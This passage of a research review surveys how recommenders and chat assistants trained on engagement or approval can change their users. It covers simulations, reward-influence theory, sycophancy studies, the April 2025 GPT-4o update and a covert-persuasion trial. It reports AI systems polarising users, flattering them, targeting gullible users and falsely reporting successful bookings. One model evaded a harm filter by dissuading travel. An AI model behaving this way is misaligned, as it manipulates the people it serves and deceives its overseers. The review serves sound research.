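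For now, most researchers rely on simulations. Pedreschi and colleagues describe one in which Ensign and colleagues sent simulated police officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The crime that officers recorded there raised the next prediction for the same districts. The simulated pattern of crime drifted away from the historical one, even though the simulation didn't change how much crime each district had. The remedy was to give less weight to crime discovered in districts that the model had chosen for patrol.

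### The diversity paradox

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial shop built from purchase histories that Amazon customers had volunteered, with 2,191 shoppers and 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins. After a six-month start-up period, the shop ran for 24 simulated months. Shoppers bought as often as they had in reality, but the simulation decided what they bought. A shopper picked from the recommender's list of 20 with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for herself. The simulation refitted the recommender to recent purchases at the end of each month.

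Barlacchi and colleagues tested seven recommenders. MostPop lists bestsellers, and ItemKNN suggests items similar to earlier purchases. BPR, SpectralCF, LightGCN, MultiVAE and NeuMF use subtler patterns in who buys what. The researchers measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all purchases are of one item.

As adoption rose from none to full, the average shopper's purchases became more even, and the coefficient fell by between 11% for LightGCN and 35% for NeuMF. For most recommenders, purchases across the whole shop became less even. LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 bestselling categories, cut collective variety by 28%. NeuMF was the exception, with collective variety at full adoption about the same as without recommendations. Shoppers who bought little hardly changed under either LightGCN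 or NeuMF.

Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. It can arise if, for example, four shoppers buy mainly tea, rice, soap and candles respectively, and a recommender persuades them all to buy coffee as well. Every basket becomes more mixed, while coffee takes a growing share of total sales. Barlacchi and colleagues note that Lee and Hosanagar had found the same pattern in a controlled experiment on a real retail site, which is better evidence than a simulation.

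*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, a follow-up by largely the same group, qualifies the result. It covers eight recommenders and adds a music service with 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. When the researchers compared adoption rates after two years, they again found that individual consumption tended to be more even at higher rates, mildly in the shop and strongly for music. Collective variety fell clearly in the shop and changed little for music. But when they fixed the adoption rate and followed the same simulated people from month to month, individual variety fell for every recommender at every rate. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety is "illusory".

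That conclusion goes too far. Variety also fell when the adoption rate was set to zero, meaning nobody ever followed a recommendation, so recommendations can't have caused that decline. It probably comes from the rule the simulated people use to choose for themselves. Of the options a person considers, 40% come from what everyone is buying, 40% from her own past purchases and 20% from things she has never tried. The rule also gives popular items more influence over people whose purchases are already uneven, so unevenness reinforces itself even without a recommender. Isolating the effect of recommendations requires comparing people with and without them at the same date. In that comparison, most individuals had somewhat more variety with recommendations than without.

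The researchers also assume that shoppers ignore prices, have no brand loyalty and don't seek novelty. The simulated shoppers follow recommendations at a rate the researchers set, however poor earlier recommendations were. Their choices shift with their history and with what is popular, but the rule behind those choices has a fixed form. These simulations can therefore show changes in behaviour, but not whether anyone's preferences have changed.

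The measure of variety also has a quirk, because it only covers things a person has already bought. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times scores 0, the most varied score possible. Someone who buys coffee nine times, and rice, soap and candles once each, scores 0.5, which counts as less varied even though they bought twice as many different things. In the music simulation, the improvement under SpectralCF came from listeners dividing their time more evenly among artists they already knew.

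## Why can maximising engagement reward changing the user?

The recommenders in the simulated shop only fitted past purchases, so their effect on what people bought was a by-product. Reinforcement learning instead compares whole sequences of actions by the total reward that follows them. A sequence can score higher because it changes the user in a way that produces more reward.

Suppose Marta watches ten minutes of repair guides an evening. The app could instead spend a week introducing her to the racers. She would watch only two minutes an evening that week, but thirty minutes of races an evening afterwards. Over the first week, the guides would total 70 minutes of viewing and the racing 14. By the tenth evening, the totals would be 100 and 104. So although training on a week's total would favour the guides, training the app to maximise her viewing over a month would favour changing Marta.

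### A reward that depends on who is watching

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, allow the reward function to change along with the person. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

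- **S**, the states of the world outside the person.
- **A**, the actions open to the system, such as showing a particular clip.
- **Θ**, the cognitive states the person can be in.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that action a, in state s and with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
- **R(s, a, s′; θ)**, the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

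A cognitive state includes a person's preferences and anything else that affects how they score an action, such as their beliefs and emotions.

The same step can now have several scores. Marta might give a feed full of races 2 out of 10 before she becomes a fan and 9 out of 10 afterwards, and the mathematics doesn't determine which score should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing, all of them flawed. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement already use one of the eight, because each click comes from the person as she is at the time. Such a system maximises

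R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃; θ₂) + …

The first action, a₀, affects this sum through the score it gets from the person as she was at the start, θ₀, and because it helps to determine θ₁, the person who will score the next step. An action that scores badly at first can therefore raise the total by changing her so that she gives later actions higher scores.

People also change without software, so measuring influence requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare a system with a policy that always does nothing. The inaction baseline is how the person would develop under that policy, described as a set of probabilities because nobody can predict it exactly. A system influences someone if it alters those probabilities. If Marta had a one in ten chance of taking up racing without the app and has a six in ten chance with it, the app influences her, even though nobody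 can tell whether she would have taken it up anyway.

Their formal test for an influence incentive is whether every policy with the highest total reward influences the person. This includes influence that is only a side effect of the best way to earn some unrelated reward.

A feed has to show something, so it isn't obvious what doing nothing would mean. In one example about a news feed, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction because a site ranked by upvotes would probably show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. With a different default, the same feed would count as having a different amount of influence.

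### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has a single user, Bob, with two cognitive states. In his natural state, Bob wants never to see conspiracy content, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. In his influenced state, he always wants to see it. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

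Natural Bob scores a push at −100, and influenced Bob scores it at +100. Doing nothing also has a score. Carroll and colleagues give another example that they call mathematically identical, in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise. Leaving Diana alone while she is tired earns +10 a step. With the same value for Bob, the totals are:

| Steps | Pushing every time | Doing nothing every time |
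|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

The system loses 100 on the first push and gains it back on the second. After two steps, it would still have done better by leaving Bob alone. Pushing is ahead from the third step, and its lead grows by 90 with every further step. Carroll and colleagues likewise conclude that for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy always pushes.

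A critic could reply that if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should be scored high enough to outweigh years of later enjoyment. Carroll and colleagues answer that if natural Bob is allowed to raise his objection to make sure he wins, influenced Bob is allowed to raise his enthusiasm for the same reason, and both could keep doing so without end. Adding the scores together also assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

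The example shows that influence can maximise engagement even when every score is sincere, but not that the influence is bad. Diana's numbers match Bob's, and many people would be glad of a trainer that got them to exercise.

Bob's scores are extreme, but Carroll and colleagues prove that a much smaller gain is enough if the horizon is long. Their theorem applies to a finite world without chance events, in which the person has just two cognitive states. She moves from the original state to the new one only if the system takes a particular action at a point it can reach, and she can never move back. Suppose some policy gets a higher long-run average reward per step after she has changed than any policy could get while leaving her unchanged. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy with the highest total reward changes her, because the gain recurs at every later step and eventually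 outweighs any reward lost in changing her.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the pushing stops, but similar arithmetic applies to him. Suppose influenced Bob scored each push at only +11, one point more than natural Bob gives for being left alone. Pushing would still earn more in total from the 112th step. In a discounted sum, the discount factor γ takes the place of the horizon. Endless pushing then beats endless inaction if γ is above 0.55 with the original scores, or above about 0.991 with the score of +11.

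The theorem concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find. It also makes the strong assumption that the person can't change back. Interests fade, and a system that has to keep renewing them incurs the losses from changing the person more than once.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

Counting only the next step's reward removes the incentive for slow influence that long horizons can create, but it can still lead a system to change the user. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait brings more reward than ordinary news at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned, which lowers the reward later.

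Suppose a trusting reader gives ordinary news 6 points and clickbait 8, but clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader gives everything 1. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait immediately, because 8 is more than 6. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 1 = 9 points, while showing news and then clickbait earns 6 + 8 = 14. A system that plans two steps ahead and makes a new plan before each item keeps showing news, because every new plan puts news first and clickbait second.

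Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also say that chat assistants trained for approval have a roughly one-step objective, which can reward flattery immediately.

Some kinds of influence earn more reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. The influencing policy earns −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. Its total is higher than that of doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, because shorter horizons leave too little time to make up the early losses and longer ones include too many of the low later scores. In a more contrived example, influence is optimal exactly when the number of steps is odd.

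A shorter planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and removes the incentive to change a person slowly for later reward, but it also removes useful abilities, such as teaching something difficult. A longer horizon includes delayed harms in the total, but only those that eventually lower the reward. If clickbait makes readers lose trust and click less, that will count against it, but readers' misery won't count if they click just as much, however far ahead the system plans. Lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait could therefore give the system an incentive to build a compulsive habit.

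### Incentives that training can hide

A system may still behave as though later steps counted even when its discount factor is set to 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the choice of training method can bring back effects the developers thought they had excluded.

Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. If engineers train a crash predictor in summer and use it in snow, its input data change, but its outputs didn't cause that change. Auto-induced shifts can be welcome, as when the predictor's warnings lead drivers to brake in time.

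Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people might mean by saying that a system has an incentive to cause such a shift:

- The incentive is **present** if causing the shift would improve the system's performance.
- It is **revealed** if the system would learn to cause the shift more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is **pursued** if the system actually does so.

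A hidden incentive is one that is present but not revealed. For example, a model would score better on a test if it had memorised the answers, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test out of the training data. A recommender could have a revealed incentive to drive away unpredictable users and still not pursue it, because working out which articles drive them away might be too hard. Hiding an incentive can be a sensible safeguard, but developers who don't realise they are relying on it may lose it by switching to another training method, even though the reward stays the same.

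#### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tasks to check which methods keep such incentives hidden. In each, a system can improve its future results by doing worse now. The system passes if it ignores that opportunity.

In the first task, a system predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best guess for the current round is zero for each. But if the system guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number now, but reduces the error on the first number in the next round.

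The second task is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In this version, the system plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns the system half a point more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. Constant defection earns −½ per round, and constant cooperation earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so only the current round should count and the system should defect. A system that cooperates fails the test, though cooperation is normally the admirable choice in this game, because it is giving up immediate reward to improve its own future conditions.

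Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Large populations with short intervals often failed the tests, even though the reward was the same.

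The failures occurred even when population-based training compared learners after every step, so they don't depend on judging learners over a longer period. They probably occur because a learner's current move is evidence of its previous one. A learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so it tends to start each round from the better row of the table. One that switches to defection gets ½ once and −½ afterwards, while cooperators keep getting 0. Copying the learners with the highest rewards therefore spreads cooperation, although no individual learner takes the future into account.

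Adding up rewards over a longer period can also reveal the incentive. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of reinforcement learning that summed rewards over each interval, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

Q-learning also failed the prisoner's dilemma test. This algorithm estimates the reward from each action and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. Even without population-based training and with a discount factor of 0, it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of the five runs shown in the main results. Q-learning mostly repeated its previous move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection usually followed defection, for a reward of −½. It therefore estimated a higher reward for cooperating, although the benefit came from having cooperated on the previous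 move.

That result was fragile. Across 30 runs, including those five, Q-learning failed 10 times. All 30 began with an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and with the previous move set to cooperation. Without a special start of this kind, the system always learned to defect. The experiment proves that a discount factor of 0 is not a guarantee, but it gives little evidence of how often such a setting would fail in practice.

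#### Swapping places

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners run in separate copies of the same environment and move to a different copy after each step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its environment, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer rewards the sacrifice. In both tests, context swapping made behaviour close to that seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning passed every run with context swapping.

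The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, the recommender put one article at the top of the page, and the user clicked on something. The simulation changed the audience in two ways. Seeing an article at the top increased that user type's interest in the topic, and user types that liked what they saw visited more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Population-based training copied the most accurate of 20 learners every ten steps.

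The rules ensured that the audience would change with or without population-based training. After a few hundred steps, one user type usually made nearly all the visits. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and the audience and its interests also shifted faster. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers infer that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

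The inference is reasonable, but accuracy isn't an independent measure of skill here, because it is partly a result of the shift: an audience made up of one type is easier to predict. The pattern also held only when the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than their interests did.

Context swapping failed on the news site. The 20 copies began with the same audience, but their audiences soon diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one was badly prepared for the next. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning, and with it, swapping made no clear difference to the shift. Real audiences differ from the start, so swapping seems least suited to recommenders with real users, which most need a remedy.

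### User tampering

Unusual training methods or a contrived starting point revealed the incentive in these experiments. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined recommenders that explicitly optimise for long-term reward. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes a person's opinions to increase later engagement.

Their argument uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It begins with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. One is interested in politics. The other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but an article about national politics will probably appeal only to the first student. Something outside the records, namely what each student cares about, therefore affects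 future clicks. If recommendations also affect what students care about, the diagram contains the path

recommendation → opinions → later clicks → reward

A system trained to increase reward can learn any available way of doing so. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if the system's recommendations can change the person in a way that raises the reward. They say that a system exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone. The inaction baseline instead compares the person with how they would have developed without the system. A feed can change people a great deal without exploiting user tampering, as long as it would have recommended the same things if its recommendations couldn't change anyone.

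It is difficult to remove the reward for changing the user. One proposal is to score recommendations against a fixed model of the user's preferences instead of her actual clicks, so that the system gains nothing by changing her. But if a friend got her interested in politics, the system would keep hiding political articles from her because the model would be out of date. Designers would have to separate the changes the system caused from other changes, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved problem.

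#### What the system learned

To find out whether an algorithm would exploit the path, they simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A click earned one point. The discount factor was 0.999, so later clicks counted almost fully. Each user began with a different chance of clicking on posts from each source:

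| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The simulation had one rule for changing users. When a left-wing or right-wing user saw a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rose, up to a limit of 75%. The rule didn't affect centrists. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

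Suppose the system uses this rule and each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth. Seven such posts would take it from 40% to the limit of 75%. The system would expect about 2.1 fewer clicks from those seven posts than if it had shown left-wing ones. After that, every left-wing post would bring an extra 0.35 clicks, so the system would make up the loss in six posts. Over all 30 posts, it could expect about 18 clicks instead of 12.

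Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although few of these users clicked on them. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing posts, which these users were now more likely to click on. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It followed the same three phases with invented users it had not trained on.

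The centrist user serves as a control. No recommendation could change this user, and the system showed them mostly centrist posts. This suggests that the system took the detour through opposing posts because the other users could be changed, not because of a quirk in the algorithm.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a simpler strategy, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then only posts from the source that had drawn the most clicks per post. It earned a similar reward. They find this troubling because training repeatedly led to tampering, even though a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. But the random phase also accidentally polarised partisan users by showing them some opposing posts, so the result doesn't show how much reward a recommender could earn without changing anyone.

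### Users built to be changeable

The main objection to all these simulations is that their designers made the users changeable and rewarded the algorithm for changing them. Carroll and colleagues chose Bob's scores. Krueger and colleagues state that their news site shifts its audience by construction. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule themselves and describe their environment as highly abstracted. An algorithm's use of these built-in effects isn't evidence that real people can be changed in the same ways.

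The objection is right about people, but it doesn't undermine the finding about training. Nobody told the Q-learning system to polarise users, or that opposing posts would have that effect. It learned from clicks alone to show those posts, even though doing so reduced clicks at first. If people are similarly changeable, and the gain is large enough to stand out from ordinary variation in their behaviour, there is no reason to expect a reward based on clicks to stop a system from learning the same strategy.

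The simulated recommender had three sources to choose from, sessions of 30 posts and five kinds of user that it could encounter repeatedly. A real recommender chooses among millions of items for people who are also hearing from friends, employers and other apps. The effect of one clip on what someone watches six months later would be hard to detect, although a large platform could look for patterns across millions of similar users.

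As with the simulated shop, the results are about behaviour, not preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and represent them all as the chance that a user clicks.

### What is known about real recommenders

Public information about long-horizon training on platforms is incomplete. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2019 talk about reinforcement learning at YouTube and a 2023 paper on using it to bring users back to a "billion scale" short-video service. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook has begun to use reinforcement learning, citing company papers from 2018 and 2020. Judging by their titles, those papers are about a general software platform and the frequency of product deliveries, so they may not show how Facebook ranks its main feed.

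A platform might also end up with a long horizon without using reinforcement learning by name. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube in 2016 chose videos by their predicted effect on watch time over a whole session. Each choice looks short-sighted, because the system picks the video with the highest prediction. But suppose a short introduction to the racers gets little watch time itself but leads to long sessions whenever races follow it. Once the feed starts showing races after the introduction, those sessions get longer. Retraining on the logs then raises the introduction's predicted value, so the feed shows it more often, and the system has learned a two-step strategy without ever planning more than one step.

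Carroll and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning on the long-term measure. The effective horizon is then the longest period the measure covers, here a session. A measure based on whether people return next month would extend it to a month.

Real systems depart from the conditions of the proof. Long-term predictions are difficult, users and content keep changing, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations for other reasons, such as variety. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet studied how much these complications limit a recommender's ability to influence people, and that it was still an open question whether the recommenders in use discover harmful long-term strategies.

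## Do assistants trained on human approval learn to steer people?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is the best-documented way that training on approval can go wrong. In simulations, such training has also produced lies and targeted manipulation. The evidence from real users supports a narrower worry that assistants agree too readily, that people often like it, and that training on their ratings can make it worse. There is much less evidence that any assistant in public use has learned from ratings to lead people towards views or choices they didn't already favour.

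### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that predicts text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards answers that score well on several reward signals. These include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the developers decide how much each one counts.

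Suppose 80% of users who blame their running shoes for a sore knee approve of an answer that agrees with them, while 60% approve of one that suggests seeing a physiotherapist first. Training on those ratings makes agreement more common, even with runners whose shoes are fine. After months of agreeable answers, users may find doubt more irritating and approve of the physiotherapist suggestion only 50% of the time. If approval of agreement stays at 80%, the gap in the next round of ratings grows from 20 points to 30. The model trained on users' ratings has then changed how they rate, which completes the feedback loop. The loop could also correct itself if people tire of flattery and start to rate it lower.

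An assistant can confirm what a user already thinks or lead him to a new view or plan. Suppose a runner with a bad knee suspects that his shoes are to blame. The assistant has confirmed his view if he leaves the conversation certain of it, but has led him to a new plan if he leaves intending to run a marathon he hadn't been considering. Confirmation can still do harm, because it can raise his confidence and change what he does. Training can also produce it more easily, since agreement tends to bring approval at once. Leading a user to a new view or plan brings approval only if he ends up more pleased with the conversation than he would have been otherwise. In principle, though, approval can reward either kind of influence, for reasons that Carroll and colleagues set out formally.

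### An experiment with exploitable users

In 2024, developers were becoming interested in training directly on users' ratings, which are free, unlike the judgements of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this training might do to a model's behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chat assistants.) They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and used language models to simulate its users. The simulated users gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers trained the model to favour the approved answers, and they repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

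| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | Report a false success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after making the harmful choice | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users made the choice |

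The model confirmed what users wanted or believed in the first two settings, and deceived or steered them in the other two. The advice setting depended on a rule that the researchers call unrealistic, under which users who made the harmful choice had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly.

At first, harmful answers could win the approval of every simulated user. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable in this way, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. When just 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the model still learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible.

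Even a small minority of exploitable users can make targeting them the policy that earns the most approval, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose exploitable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time. If two of 100 users are exploitable, giving everyone sound advice earns 79 approvals on average, and encouraging everyone earns about 12. Encouraging only the two exploitable users and giving the rest sound advice earns about 80. A developer watching the average would see a rise of only about one approval per 100 users.

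The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tested worked poorly. When they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of it, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. They also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the trained model from reporting false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and none when 2% of users were exploitable. Adding safety examples improved the test scores without removing the harm.

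The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people give exploitable ratings, but it does show that a model can learn to exploit such ratings even when they are rare. Training over longer horizons, of up to ten steps, was unstable and produced little more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. Williams and colleagues attribute this result to their training method and expect better methods to change it.

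### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, a problem involving users' ratings arose in a real product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

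The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

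User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. A small number of users had tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' response. If people's ratings reward flattery during training, a final check based on similar ratings is unlikely to catch it.

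The episode is good evidence that real ratings can help make a model more sycophantic, though OpenAI published no figures that separate the effect of the new signal from the effects of the other changes. The update was fully in place for about three days before the rollback began, so people's standards had little time to change, and the episode is poor evidence about the whole feedback loop.

### What agreement does to people's judgement

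Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 then-current models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of them.

Two experiments then measured the effect on people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

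After the live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, the differences were about 2 points for being right and 1.4 points for willingness to repair. People also rated the agreeable answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

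Both experiments compared a chatbot that agreed with people to one that disapproved. Neither had a group that formed a view without AI, so some of the difference could come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured reliance by asking people, after a single session, about their intention to return.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing comparison with people who decided alone. It gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended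 up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone (a standard deviation is a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite.

One-sided advice can still contain something new. A person inclined to put all her savings into shares may hear four arguments for doing so and two against, and the two against may be new to her. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, people with opposing leanings converged less, but they still ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone.

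The two studies seem to conflict on what people like. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the agreeable chatbot, whereas those in Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results could be right if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then falls. Training on ratings would then push models towards that point and keep them there. The topic probably matters too, since people may want support in a quarrel with a sister more than in a choice of investments.

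Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. The frequent users may have learned to discount the flattery, although they could differ from others for many reasons. If they did learn this, experience with assistants would make people's standards stricter and weaken the loop.

### How people rate the conversations that may harm them

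Experiments like these use brief, low-stakes conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, over a week in December 2025. They use the term "disempowerment potential" for the risk that a conversation might distort a person's picture of reality, replace her own value judgements, or lead her to act against her values. Claude models classified the conversations, and over 95% of their severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

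Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory.

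When conversations distorted people's view of reality, the model usually confirmed something they already suspected. It less often invented false claims outright. People brought a suspicion, asked whether they were right, received an emphatic yes and built on it, often over dozens of exchanges. This small feedback loop happens within a single conversation and doesn't require retraining the model.

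Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements, which they often regretted. People can mark down only the influence they notice, so training a model on these ratings would do little to discourage influence they miss.

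The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. People who leave ratings also differ from other users. Risky conversations became more common in this data during the year, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the change came from the models, the users or which conversations people chose to rate. None of these studies followed the same people through successive updates, so it remains a conjecture that changes in people's standards change their ratings.

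The reward a developer uses also differs from raw approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the answers overall, so the model didn't favor disempowering answers much or select against them.

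People may also approve of an assistant that changes their beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot argued for or against the theory, and could substantially raise or lower belief in it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative, and trusted AI more, than people who heard the case against. Telling the chatbot to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. The researchers told the chatbot which side to take, so the experiment doesn't show that ratings would lead a model to choose the false side, but ratings wouldn't reliably prevent that choice.

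### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot with a slight bias changes people's minds more over months than a chatbot can in one conversation. For four weeks, 3,160 people used a chatbot service that the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other group had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some people in this second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

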